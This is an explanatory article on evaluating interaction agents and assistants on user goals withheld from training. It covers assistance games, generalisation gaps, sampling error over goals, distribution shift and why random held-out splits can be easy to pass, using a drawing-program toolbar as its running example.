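# Testing whether an interaction agent handles user goals it was not trained on

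## Interaction agents, user goals and what counts as unseen

An interaction agent is a trained system that helps a person reach a goal by adapting an interface, conversing, or acting alongside them. Examples include adaptive menus, dialogue systems that book tables, building partners in games, and language-model assistants. A user goal is the outcome the person wants from one episode of interaction. Developers train an agent on a set of user goals, but people then bring goals that were not in that set. To find out whether the agent still helps, researchers keep some goals out of training and test the agent on those. The meaning of the results depends on which goals they keep out, whether the agent is given the goal or has to infer it, and how they score its behaviour.

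A running example is a drawing program with sixty commands in its menus and a toolbar with room for four. A user wants to make a poster with a red border and a centred title, but the program's only input is her clicks. When she draws a rectangle, the toolbar changes to show line colour, line width, text and alignment. If she needs those buttons next, she avoids several trips through the menus. If not, she loses a second or two reading them. In *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) trained a toolbar of this kind for a virtual-reality editor of game characters.

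### Told goals and hidden goals

Many agents are given the goal directly. A car's navigation system gets an address, and a chat assistant gets a typed instruction. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system with numerical rewards for the results of its actions, researchers call this set-up goal-conditioned. Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal $g$ as an input alongside the current state $s$, so the agent picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. The agent doesn't have to infer $g$, but it can still encounter goals that don't fit the input format. According to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), goal-conditioned methods do not reliably extend to rewards that no single end state captures. "Keep the layout tidy while I work" is a request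 of this kind.

A hidden goal is one that the user knows and the agent must infer from the user's behaviour. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email client that must infer from a user's actions whether urgent work mail or messages from friends matter more to them, then sort messages and suggest replies accordingly. An agent like this can fail on an unseen goal because it infers the wrong goal, or because it infers the right one but never learned how to help with it. The first kind of failure does not arise when the agent is told the goal.

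The difference is large in practice. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants to help build houses in an environment based on Minecraft, a block-building game. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan but struggled to help at all when the plan was hidden.

Language-model assistants often fall between the two cases, because people type instructions that leave things out. *LHAW* (2026) recreates this by deleting or blurring parts of a complete task before giving it to the agent. The agent may question a simulated user (a program that plays the user, here a language model) that has the full version. In *UserBench* (2025), agents also had to draw out preferences through conversation. The leading models of the time gave answers that matched all of the user's intents only 20% of the time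 on average, and even the best of them elicited less than 30% of the preferences by asking. Newer models may do better, but a typed instruction can still leave most of the goal hidden.

### The contextual decision process

Four terms recur from here on. An *episode* is one stretch of interaction from a start to an end, such as the making of one poster. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action; Gori and colleagues call it the agent's "rulebook". The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

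$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The *goal distribution* is the set of probabilities with which goals turn up, and it can differ between training, testing and use.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put these pieces into one object, the contextual Markov decision process:

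$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c)).$$

The context $c$ is whatever distinguishes one instance of a task from another. Examples are the random seed of a game level, the friction in a simulator and the patient a doctor is seeing. For an interaction agent, the natural choice is the user's goal, and the toolbar then supplies the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the drawing program |
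|---|---|---|
| $S'$ | underlying states | the drawing so far, the open menu, the toolbar's contents |
| $A$ | the agent's actions | which four commands to show |
| $O$, $\phi$ | observations, and the function that produces them from state and context | what the toolbar software can register |
| $T$ | transition probabilities | how the screen changes, including the user's next click |
| $R$ | reward | for instance, a penalty for each trip through the menus |
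| $C$, $p(c)$ | possible contexts and their distribution | possible drawings, and how often people want each |
| $p(s' \mid c)$ | starting state given the context | usually a blank page |

The process is contextual because $c$ cannot change during an episode, so the probability of a transition from $(s, c)$ to $(s', c')$ is zero unless $c' = c$. A real user's goal can change, however. Someone may start on a poster and end up with an invitation, and then the modeller must either declare a new episode or treat "a poster, then an invitation" as a single goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the assumption a little by letting the user's preference vary from round to round, provided that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. Its proof therefore also excludes users whose preferences change in response to the agent's help.

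The same notation covers goals the agent is told and goals hidden from it. If the observation includes $c$, the agent knows the goal. If $\phi$ leaves $c$ out, the goal is hidden, and a policy that uses only the current screen will usually be too weak, because a single click on "rectangle" fits many more drawings than a sequence of six clicks does. Kirk and colleagues therefore let the policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions.

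### Expected return and the generalisation gap

To set up a test, researchers choose a set of training goals $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test goals $C_{\text{test}}$, both subsets of $C$. The rule that decides which goals stay out of training is the held-out split. Within each set the goals keep their relative probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to one. The policy's expected return on a set is its average return over the goals in it:

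$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C'}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p'(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{M}_c$ is the process with the goal pinned to $c$, $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected return on that one goal, and $p'$ is the rescaled distribution on $C'$. The generalisation gap is the training average minus the test average:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

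A small gap between training and test return does not by itself show that an agent performs well. In an invented example, return is the share of menu trips that the toolbar saves. One toolbar saves 60% on training goals and 45% on test goals, a gap of 15 points. Another fills its slots at random and saves 5% on both, so its gap is zero even though it saves far fewer trips. Kirk and colleagues make the same observation about random policies in general. They add that when the test goals do not come from the training distribution, they may be easier than the training goals, in which case the gap can be zero despite a real loss of skill.

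They still see a use for the gap, because a developer who needs assurance that performance after release will resemble performance in training may prefer a policy with a smaller gap even if its test score is lower. But they recommend return on the test set as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. This seems clearly right for interaction agents, because a small gap doesn't benefit users if the agent's help is equally poor in training and testing.

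### Assistance games

The contextual process treats the user as part of the environment, one of the causes of what happens on screen. An assistance game instead treats the user as a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition that most later work builds on. Fern and colleagues had already studied a narrower version, the hidden-goal decision process, in which the user is still part of the environment.

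At the start, the game draws an initial state and a parameter $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know. Only the user sees $\theta$. At each step, both players act and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the user's action and $a^R$ the agent's. The parameter can encode any goal. In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, it is the full plan of the house. For a coding assistant, they suggest, it could be the tests that the finished program should pass. Because the reward is shared, the agent does well only by serving the user's goal, so it has a reason to find out what that goal is.

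Finding out means updating a belief. After watching the user take actions $a_1^H, \dots, a_t^H$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_t$, an agent that knows how the user behaves can compute

$$P(\theta \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi^H(a_i^H \mid s_i, \theta).$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the user's policy, in the simple case where it depends only on the state and $\theta$. So the meaning of a click depends on what the same user would have clicked under every other goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence as distinctive of assistance games.

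An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how much a user's awareness of the agent can matter. A user wants paperclips and staples, with weight $\theta$ on each paperclip and $1-\theta$ on each staple. The user makes two items first, then the agent makes either ninety of one item or fifty of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$ and the agent initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A user who acts as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1.00. An agent that expects such users infers that $\theta$ lies between 0.5 and 1, averages that to 0.75, and makes ninety paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this user. If the user instead made one of each, and the agent took that as a sign of near-indifference, it would make fifty of each, worth 50. The user would give up 0.04 to gain 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally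 that behaviour that is optimal in isolation need not be optimal in the game, so a user who knows about the agent has reason to behave differently from one who does not.

If the user's policy stays fixed, the game becomes a decision problem with one decision-maker and a hidden context, as in the previous sections. Most held-out tests take this form because they use a fixed simulated user.

The shared reward gives the agent credit for the user's own work, so the score on unseen goals can be high even when the agent contributes nothing. On houses that the assistant had not seen in training, Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated builder working alone completed 70.8% of the plan with 200 block placements and removals. With a PPO-trained assistant, the pair completed 71.6% and the builder needed 203 actions, but the assistant built 0.0% of the house. With an assistant trained using their new method,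 the pair completed 79.8%, the builder needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27.0% of the house.

### Three senses of "unseen"

An unseen goal is one that did not occur in the agent's training episodes. Very different tests can easily satisfy this definition.

In a same-distribution test, the test goals are a **new draw** from the procedure that produced the training goals. For example, the developers of the drawing program might write a random generator of poster designs, train on 800 of its outputs and test on 200 others. Laidlaw and colleagues' test is roughly of this type, since its training and test houses are separate sets taken from one collection.

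A goal can be unseen because it is **a new combination**. For example, training may include red borders and centred titles, but never both together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation: the agent has met each factor's value, but not that pairing of values. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) use "goal generalisation" in this sense in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, for unseen tasks that require a policy to combine what it already knows. In *MESA* (2026), a robotics benchmark, a robot must put an apple on a plate after training on putting the apple on a tray and cheese on the plate.

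A goal is of **a new kind** when some part of it lies outside anything in training. For example, the agent trained on still posters and the user wants an animation, or every training poster had at most three elements and the user wants one with twelve. Kirk and colleagues call this extrapolation.

Tests of new combinations and tests of new kinds are both shifted tests, meaning that the test goals come from a procedure that differs from the training procedure in a stated way. They differ in difficulty, and Kirk and colleagues offer a rough ordering of such designs.

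These senses overlap. In some of *MESA*'s tasks, the robot must put fish and garlic in a pan, although its training tasks only involved moving one object at a time. In others, it must open a container, put something in and close it, although no training task included both opening and closing. The robot has trained on each component but not on tasks that combine them this way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) covers such cases with four grades. Its "in distribution" grade consists of transformations identical to the training ones, which would not count as unseen under the definition here. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, use two grades, with 9 tasks from the training distribution and 17 from outside it. A reader who meets the phrase "out-of-distribution goals" therefore has to look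 up how the researchers built the split, because the goal alone doesn't show why it was missing from training. A red border with a centred title may be missing by chance or because the researchers excluded the pairing, and the agent's preparation for it differs between the two cases.

### Working at once and adapting

The last ambiguity is what it means to "handle" a new goal. In Kirk and colleagues' definition of the zero-shot case, the policy gets no further training and no data from the test goals, and its score is the return within a single episode. It may adapt during that episode. If the goal is hidden, it has to adapt, because at the first click the toolbar has only its prior and can improve on it only by observing the user. "Works at once" therefore means that help arrives within the first episode, early enough to matter. An agent that receives the goal can reasonably be held to a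 stricter standard, which is to act well from the first step.

Other research allows several episodes with the same goal. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that train on many tasks in order to learn new ones quickly. Their objective ignores the return from the first $K$ episodes of each task, so a larger $K$ lets the agent try risky experiments, while with $K = 0$ its return counts from the first step. A person drawing one poster gives the agent no practice episodes, so a score that excludes early attempts is a poor measure of how well the toolbar would serve her.

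Meta-learning agents also typically observe the reward after each action, so they can discover a hidden goal by trial and error. The assistant policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition observes only states and actions, so it must infer the goal from what the user does. An agent's success at discovering goals from rewards is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can infer them from a user's behavior.

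The label "zero-shot" does not reliably separate these cases. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, point out that methods called "zero-shot RL" usually need many reward-labelled examples of the new task before they act, so they do not fit the ordinary meaning of doing well on a first attempt with no prior data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also excludes methods that learn a task from the running record of their own attempts, because they usually need many episodes. For any reported success on an unseen goal, it is worth checking how many episodes the agent had with that goal before scoring began, and what it observed in them.

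## What a score on randomly withheld goals establishes

Same-distribution tests are common in reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues give the example of Procgen, a set of computer games with randomly generated levels. Researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game, then score it on levels from the generator's whole range. Suppose the developers of the drawing program withhold 1,000 designs from their poster generator and count an episode as a success when the toolbar saves the user at least half of her usual menu trips. Suppose also that the toolbar succeeds on 93.2% of the withheld designs.

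### The claim that the score supports

The score supports the narrow claim that this toolbar will succeed about 93.2% of the time on new designs from the same generator, with the same users and interface. More generally, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) state in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error certifies future performance only on new samples from exactly the training distribution.

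The guarantee comes from the random draw and requires no knowledge of how the toolbar works, so it holds equally for a toolbar that tracks what the user is trying to make and for one that exploits a quirk of the generator. For the same reason, it covers only goals from the same generator. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct families of tasks in which success on new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. Expecting success on goals from another source requires an assumption about how those goals resemble the old ones.

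Failure is much easier to interpret than success. If the toolbar succeeds on only 30% of the withheld designs, the developers can't claim that it handles unseen posters, because the test conditions were about as favorable as they could be. To draw this conclusion, they need enough designs to rule out bad luck and some reason to think that a four-button toolbar could have done better, but they don't need to know anything about future users.

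A pass on randomly withheld goals shows that an agent has not merely memorised its training goals. Memorisation is a real risk, since Kirk and colleagues report that policies trained and tested on a single environment often fail when only the random seed changes. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) call a random held-out split the weakest of the three tests they propose for language-model agents, because "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". However, they are asking whether a ranking of agents holds up on the split, and "uninformative" is too strong for a pass by a single agent.

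### Counting goals instead of episodes

Even the narrow claim has a margin of error. If the developers draw $n$ goals independently and score each between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the test average $\hat{s}$ is likely to stray from the true average $s$:

$$P\left(|\hat{s} - s| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $n = 1{,}000$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.043$, so at 95% confidence the toolbar's true success rate lies within about 4.3 percentage points of 93.2%. With $n = 200$, the margin would be 9.6 points. The margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many goals.

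The $n$ in this formula counts goals, and it is easy to put episodes there by mistake. Suppose the developers had only 20 designs and ran 50 episodes with each. That also makes 1,000 episodes, but episodes with the same design tend to succeed or fail together. If the toolbar never offers the text tool at the right moment for one design, it will probably fail at that design all 50 times. With $k$ goals, $m$ episodes per goal and a correlation $\rho$ between episodes that share a goal, the effective number of independent observations is

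$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For $k = 20$, $m = 50$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $1{,}000 / 25.5$, or about 39. The margin is about five times as wide as it would be with 1,000 independent goals. Running more episodes barely helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed 40 with 20 goals and this correlation. Trying 40 different designs once each would be as informative, with a twenty-fifth as many episodes.

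*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping and account assistants on written scenarios, each with its own user goal. It used 157 scenarios for training and 51 for testing, and ran every test scenario ten times. Training a language model on a stronger model's successful conversations raised its success rate on the test scenarios from 65.64% to 77.34%. Training it on its own successes raised the rate to 67.11%. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the 510 conversations per agent would give about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the 95% margin around 77.34% would be roughly 8.5 points, compared with 3.6 if all were independent. The trained and untrained agents faced the same scenarios, which usually makes the difference between their scores less noisy than either score. Even so, a gain of 1.5 points on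 51 goals is weak evidence that training a model on its own successes would help on a new set of goals.

The calculation changes when the pool of goals is finite and the developers test every goal they did not train on. Suppose the program offered exactly 25 poster templates, and the developers trained on 20 and tested on the other five. Those five are all the untrained templates, so there is no sampling error over goals. The remaining noise comes from variation between episodes, and here running more episodes does reduce it. Having only five test goals therefore does little to weaken a claim about how this toolbar handles those templates, but it does weaken a claim about the training method, because a different split might have left out harder templates. The only other doubt is about goals outside the 25.

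### When the mix of goals changes

An average over goals depends on how often each goal occurs. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 withheld designs are short, with a few elements, and 100 are long. The toolbar succeeds on 98% of the short designs and 50% of the long ones:

$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 93.2\%.$$

After release, it turns out that 60% of the posters people want are long. The toolbar is exactly as good at each kind as before, but its average is now

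$$0.4 \times 98\% + 0.6 \times 50\% = 69.2\%.$$

So a fall of 24 points can occur without any unfamiliar kind of goal. In general, if $s_k$ is the success rate on goals of kind $k$ in the test and $q_k$ is the share of that kind in use, the expected success in use is

$$s_{\text{use}} = \sum_k q_k \, s_k.$$

This reweighting lets a developer predict the effect of a new mix without running another test. For the prediction to hold, every kind of goal that occurs in use must also occur in the test, since otherwise some $s_k$ is missing. Goals of each kind must also be about as hard in use as in the test. If "long" goals had five elements in the generator but have twelve in use, the 50% no longer applies.

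Reweighting also makes the prediction less precise, because it gives more weight to the kind of design that was rarest in the test. Under the normal approximation, which is tighter than Hoeffding's bound for scores near 100%, the margin of error is about 1.6 points for the 93.2% score and about 5.9 points for the 69.2% prediction. The second margin is wider because that prediction depends mostly on the results for 100 long designs. A developer who expects the mix to change would do better to test equal numbers of each kind and apply the weights afterwards.

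Changes in the mix of test cases explain some of the observed losses in performance. In image classification, *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) grouped test images by a score for how confusing they were to a trained model. Error rates rose with this score, and the shifted test sets contained more of the confusing images, which accounted for much of the drop in accuracy.

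For an interaction agent, it matters how one defines the kinds. Chuang and colleagues broke their results down by the number of turns in the conversation:

| Conversation length | Share | Before training | After training on a stronger model's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 turns | 40.35% | 74.75% | 82.44% |
| 3–4 turns | 35.04% | 69.51% | 85.39% |
| 5 or more turns | 24.61% | 42.75% | 69.44% |

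If half of all conversations in use were long, 30% medium and 20% short, reweighting would put the untrained agent at about 57%, down from 65%. But the length of a conversation depends partly on the agent, because misunderstanding the user or asking an unnecessary question turns a short conversation into a long one. The shares in the table don't correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 51, so the same scenario probably appears in more than one row. Weighting the trained agent's results by the table's shares gives 80.3%, not the 77.34% that Chuang and colleagues report overall, perhaps because its conversations had different lengths. Reweighting is safer with categories fixed before the agent acts, such as the number of elements in the poster or the number of requests in the user's goal.

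### Kinds of goal that the test left out

Suppose now that 20% of what people want from the drawing program is animation, and the test contained only posters. No reweighting can fill this gap. If a share $u$ of goals in use is of untested kinds and the agent succeeds at rate $s$ on the rest, then all that follows is

$$(1-u)\,s \;\le\; s_{\text{use}} \;\le\; (1-u)\,s + u.$$

The lower end assumes that the toolbar fails at every animation, and the upper end that it succeeds at every one. With $u = 0.2$ and $s = 93.2\%$, success in use can lie anywhere from 74.6% to 94.6%. If the posters also shift towards long designs, so that $s$ is 69.2%, the range is 55.4% to 75.4%.

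The width of the range equals the untested share. Testing a million more posters would give an almost exact estimate of $s$, but the range would still be 20 points wide. The developers can narrow it only by testing some animations or by having evidence that toolbars that do well on posters also do well on animations.

### The case for the same-distribution score

Other tasks provide good evidence of this second sort. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They scored each model on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line when the two scores were plotted against each other, so one score closely predicted the other. For 1,060 classifiers of small photographs, tested on a newly collected set, the line explained 99.7%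 of the variation in shifted accuracy. For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world, it explained 98.4%. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

The line is straight only after a change of scale, the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues explain it with a simple model. Two classes of data form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, then adds a push in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

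$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}),$$

with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 81.5% and one with 98% falls to about 92.5%. Both lose accuracy, but the better one stays better. The reason is that in many dimensions a random push is unlikely to line up with the particular direction that any one classifier relies on.

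If this held for the toolbar, developers could choose between candidates by their poster scores and expect the winner to be best at animations too. That would be valuable because same-distribution tests take little effort to run. But developers still wouldn't know how well the winner handles animations. To fit the line, they would need animation scores for at least a few toolbars, so they would have to run the shifted test anyway. Same-distribution scores can't establish that there is a line, but they can replace some shifted testing once the line is known.

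### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. When detecting tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. Adding plain random noise to photographs also weakened the relationship, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their model predicts. The model also predicts that the linear relationship can fail when someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the classifiers.

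Higher accuracy on familiar data can even go with lower accuracy on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of existing networks on the tumour images for different lengths of time. Within a given network, longer training tended to raise accuracy on familiar hospitals and lower it on the new one. They found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets. This happens when a model relies more on a feature that helps in one distribution but misleads in the other. For example, if the generator nearly always colours a rectangle straight after drawing it and real users seldom do, a toolbar that learns this pattern more thoroughly will score higher on generated posters but help real users less.

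Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies had missed the reversals. When they pooled all their networks and kept only those trained for ten epochs (ten passes through the data), the inverse pattern disappeared. Comparing many architectures, each trained in the standard way, can therefore hide a trade-off. The trade-off matters for model selection because developers usually save several versions of an agent during training and keep the one with the best same-distribution score. On data with such a trade-off, this rule discards the versions that would cope best with the shift.

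Labelling errors in the training data can also reverse the relationship between accuracy in and out of distribution. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models that were more accurate in distribution were also more accurate out of distribution when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate when many were. This happened with both coloured digits and satellite images. On the satellite images, the relationship stayed positive if training stopped before the model had fitted the wrong labels. Interaction agents plausibly face the same problem, since developers often have to guess from a log what the user wanted.

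More recent work questions how much one can infer from the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which the trend reverses. They found coherent subsets, sometimes covering more than half of the test set, where higher accuracy in distribution predicted lower accuracy out of distribution. Averaging over the whole set had hidden these reversals. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the line to the choice of benchmarks, arguing that popular shifted tests leave out the changes in misleading features that would hurt a model. If that is right, a line indicates that the shift was mild. A toolbar's developers can't tell from poster scores alone whether the shift from posters to animations is mild,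 so they can't skip the test on animations by assuming the line holds.

### Language models and agents

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that label one image at a time. An interaction agent's early mistakes change what it sees next, so the pattern may not carry over. Fewer tests cover language models and agents, and their results are mixed.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven shifted datasets. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% on its training distribution, 86.0% on one shifted dataset and 49.7%, about chance, on another. To test whether doing better than expected on one shifted dataset goes with doing so on another, they predicted each shifted score from the in-distribution score at successive points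 in training and correlated the prediction errors. The correlations were positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models. Success on one shifted test is therefore also a limited guide to performance under other shifts. However, the models are small by current standards, and the study covers only one task.

Some disagreement between tests may reflect unfamiliarity with the format. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), language models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems when tested directly, but the rankings agreed much better once each model had first adapted to each set by reinforcement learning. This supports the idea of a common underlying ability. It is less reassuring for users, because the agent they use has not first adapted to their kind of goal.

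*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compares how multi-step agents perform on familiar and new types of task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agents trained on four types of task, including cleaning and heating objects. They were then tested on withheld instances of those types and on two new types, cooling an object and finding and placing two objects. On three of the four familiar types, ordinary reinforcement learning raised success by more than 20% over prompting the same model without training. On the new types, it raised success from 42.8% to 58.1% for cooling and from 21.2% to 36.0% for two objects. Testing only on the familiar types would not have revealed that the trained agent still fails nearly two-thirds of the time on two-object tasks.

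Sometimes the gains don't carry over at all. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes small language models trained by reinforcement learning on questions about what characters in a story know and believe. An agent must make similar inferences when the user's goal is hidden. The models improved markedly on withheld questions from the training sources. On a benchmark that none had trained on, the untrained model scored 59.2% and the trained ones between 56.9% and 61.8%. In one of the worst cases, training on one source cut accuracy on another from 27% to 14.5%. A developer who looked only at the withheld questions would have seen clear progress in every case.

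A contest for industrial maintenance agents shows how hard it is to settle with small tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar goals. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the teams' scores on 11 public scenarios with their scores on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar classes of equipment. In the planning track, the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), but the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden scenarios. In the execution track, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the rankings had almost no relation, with a correlation of −0.13.

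The execution result is weak evidence against the line, even though it looks like a striking counterexample. It covers 13 entries with only five distinct public scores, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.64 to 0.45. The public leader's fall from 72.73% to 45.45% is a drop from eight of 11 scenarios to five. Every entry also used the same language model, with changes allowed only to certain parts of the code, so the agents probably differed much less in ability than Miller and colleagues' classifiers did. With only 11 scenarios, noise can easily hide such small differences. The teams had also developed their entries against the public scenarios, so the public score is a less clean measure than a test on freshly withheld goals.

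Developers often have to choose among a few similar candidates. Even where the line holds across a wide range of models, it is little help in choosing between two toolbars that score 92% and 93% on withheld posters.

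## Why randomly withheld goals can be easy to pass

A goal can be new to an agent even though every part of it is familiar. Most user goals consist of a few parts, such as a border colour and a title position, or a destination and a day of travel. When researchers withhold whole goals at random, the parts and most of the ways of combining them stay in training.

### Overlap in a 243-goal toolbar

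Langerak and colleagues trained an agent to choose the items in a three-slot toolbar that a user needs to edit a game character. The character has five attributes (shoes, shirt, glasses, backpack and dance) with three values each, so there are only $3^5 = 243$ possible characters. Each episode's goal is one of these, drawn with equal probability, and the agent does not observe it. Training on roughly half of the goals was enough for the agent to handle all of them, though Langerak and colleagues caution that the seen and unseen goals came from the same distribution.

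The figures below are arithmetic on that design, not results from the experiment. Suppose that training uses $n$ goals picked at random. A combination of $j$ particular values appears in $3^{5-j}$ characters, and training misses it only if the split withholds all of them:

$$P(\text{missing}) = \binom{243 - 3^{5-j}}{n} \Big/ \binom{243}{n}.$$

For example, 27 characters have both blue shoes and a pink backpack. If training uses 121 goals, the probability that it includes none of these 27 characters is about 1.7 in a billion.

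| Combination | Number possible | Expected missing with 121 training goals | Expected missing with 24 training goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 15 | under $10^{-30}$ | 0.0005 |
| Pairs of values | 90 | 0.00000015 | 4.6 |
| Triples | 270 | 0.47 | 104 |
| Sets of four | 405 | 51 | 296 |
| Complete characters | 243 | 122 | 219 |

So an agent that trains on half of the goals will almost certainly see every value and every pair of values, and it will miss an average of about 0.5 of the 270 triples.

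The withheld characters also closely resemble characters in training. Each character has ten neighbours that differ from it in exactly one attribute. With 121 training goals, an average of five of a withheld character's neighbours are in training, and the probability that none are is about 0.08%. In more than 90% of random splits, all 122 withheld characters have at least one neighbour in training. With only 24 training goals, the probability that a withheld character has no neighbour in training rises to about a third, so a pass would be considerably stronger evidence that the agent can handle new goals.

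### One rule that serves every goal

Overlap alone doesn't make a test easy. The complete combination might still matter, if the right way to help with red shoes depended on the rest of the outfit. In this design it doesn't, because drawing uniformly from all 243 characters makes the attributes independent:

$$P(\text{backpack} = v \mid \text{shoes, shirt, glasses, dance}) = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A user who has chosen red shoes and a red shirt is no more likely than anyone else to want a red backpack. Her clicks carry no information about the values she wants for attributes she hasn't set. But they do show which ones are done, and a toolbar can use this by following a simple rule to stop offering those attributes.

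The rule works equally well for every goal. At the start, the character already has one value for each attribute, so only the other two values of each attribute can be useful, which makes ten items. If the user makes no mistakes, each attribute she sets removes two items from the list. Once she has set four, two items remain, and both fit in the three slots. An episode ends when the character matches the target, so if it is still running, she must need one of those two. The toolbar then always shows the right item for any of the 243 characters, including those not used in training.

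The same rule would explain an episode that Langerak and colleagues describe. The toolbar suggested a blue backpack, the user picked glasses instead, and the toolbar then suggested the backpack again. They interpret this as implicit reasoning about the user's intentions, but a toolbar that only crosses off the glasses would also suggest the backpack again.

The independence is not quite complete. The training procedure controls how many attributes differ from the target at the start, and gradually raises that number as the agents succeed more often, so an agent can learn how many changes to expect. The simulated user, which learns alongside the toolbar, may also settle into a regular order of clicks. But neither pattern depends on whether a character was in the training set, so an agent that exploits them will still pass the test.

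A pass rules out memorisation, since a toolbar that offered only the items needed to complete one of its 121 training characters would fail on the rest. It shows that the toolbar has learned a procedure that works for both training and withheld characters, which is useful to anyone who wants one of the 243. But it doesn't show that the toolbar can work out an unfamiliar preference from a user's behaviour. For example, real users might prefer matching colours, and uniform training goals wouldn't teach a toolbar to notice that.

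### Familiar names in dialogue data

In more realistic data, some goals are more common than others, and a random split keeps them about as common in the test set as in training. In MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of more than 10,000 written conversations, one crowd-worker plays a user with an assigned goal and another plays the booking system. Researchers use it to test dialogue state trackers, the components that turn a conversation into a list of what the user wants. *CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for seven types of entry in these lists, including hotel names and taxi destinations, between 95.6% and 99.5% of the values in the test conversations also occurred in training. Entries also appeared together about as often in the test set as in training. When users stated the size of their party at a restaurant, the day made up 38.8% of the other details they gave with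 it in training and 36.9% in the test, while the type of food made up 2.1% and 1.6%.

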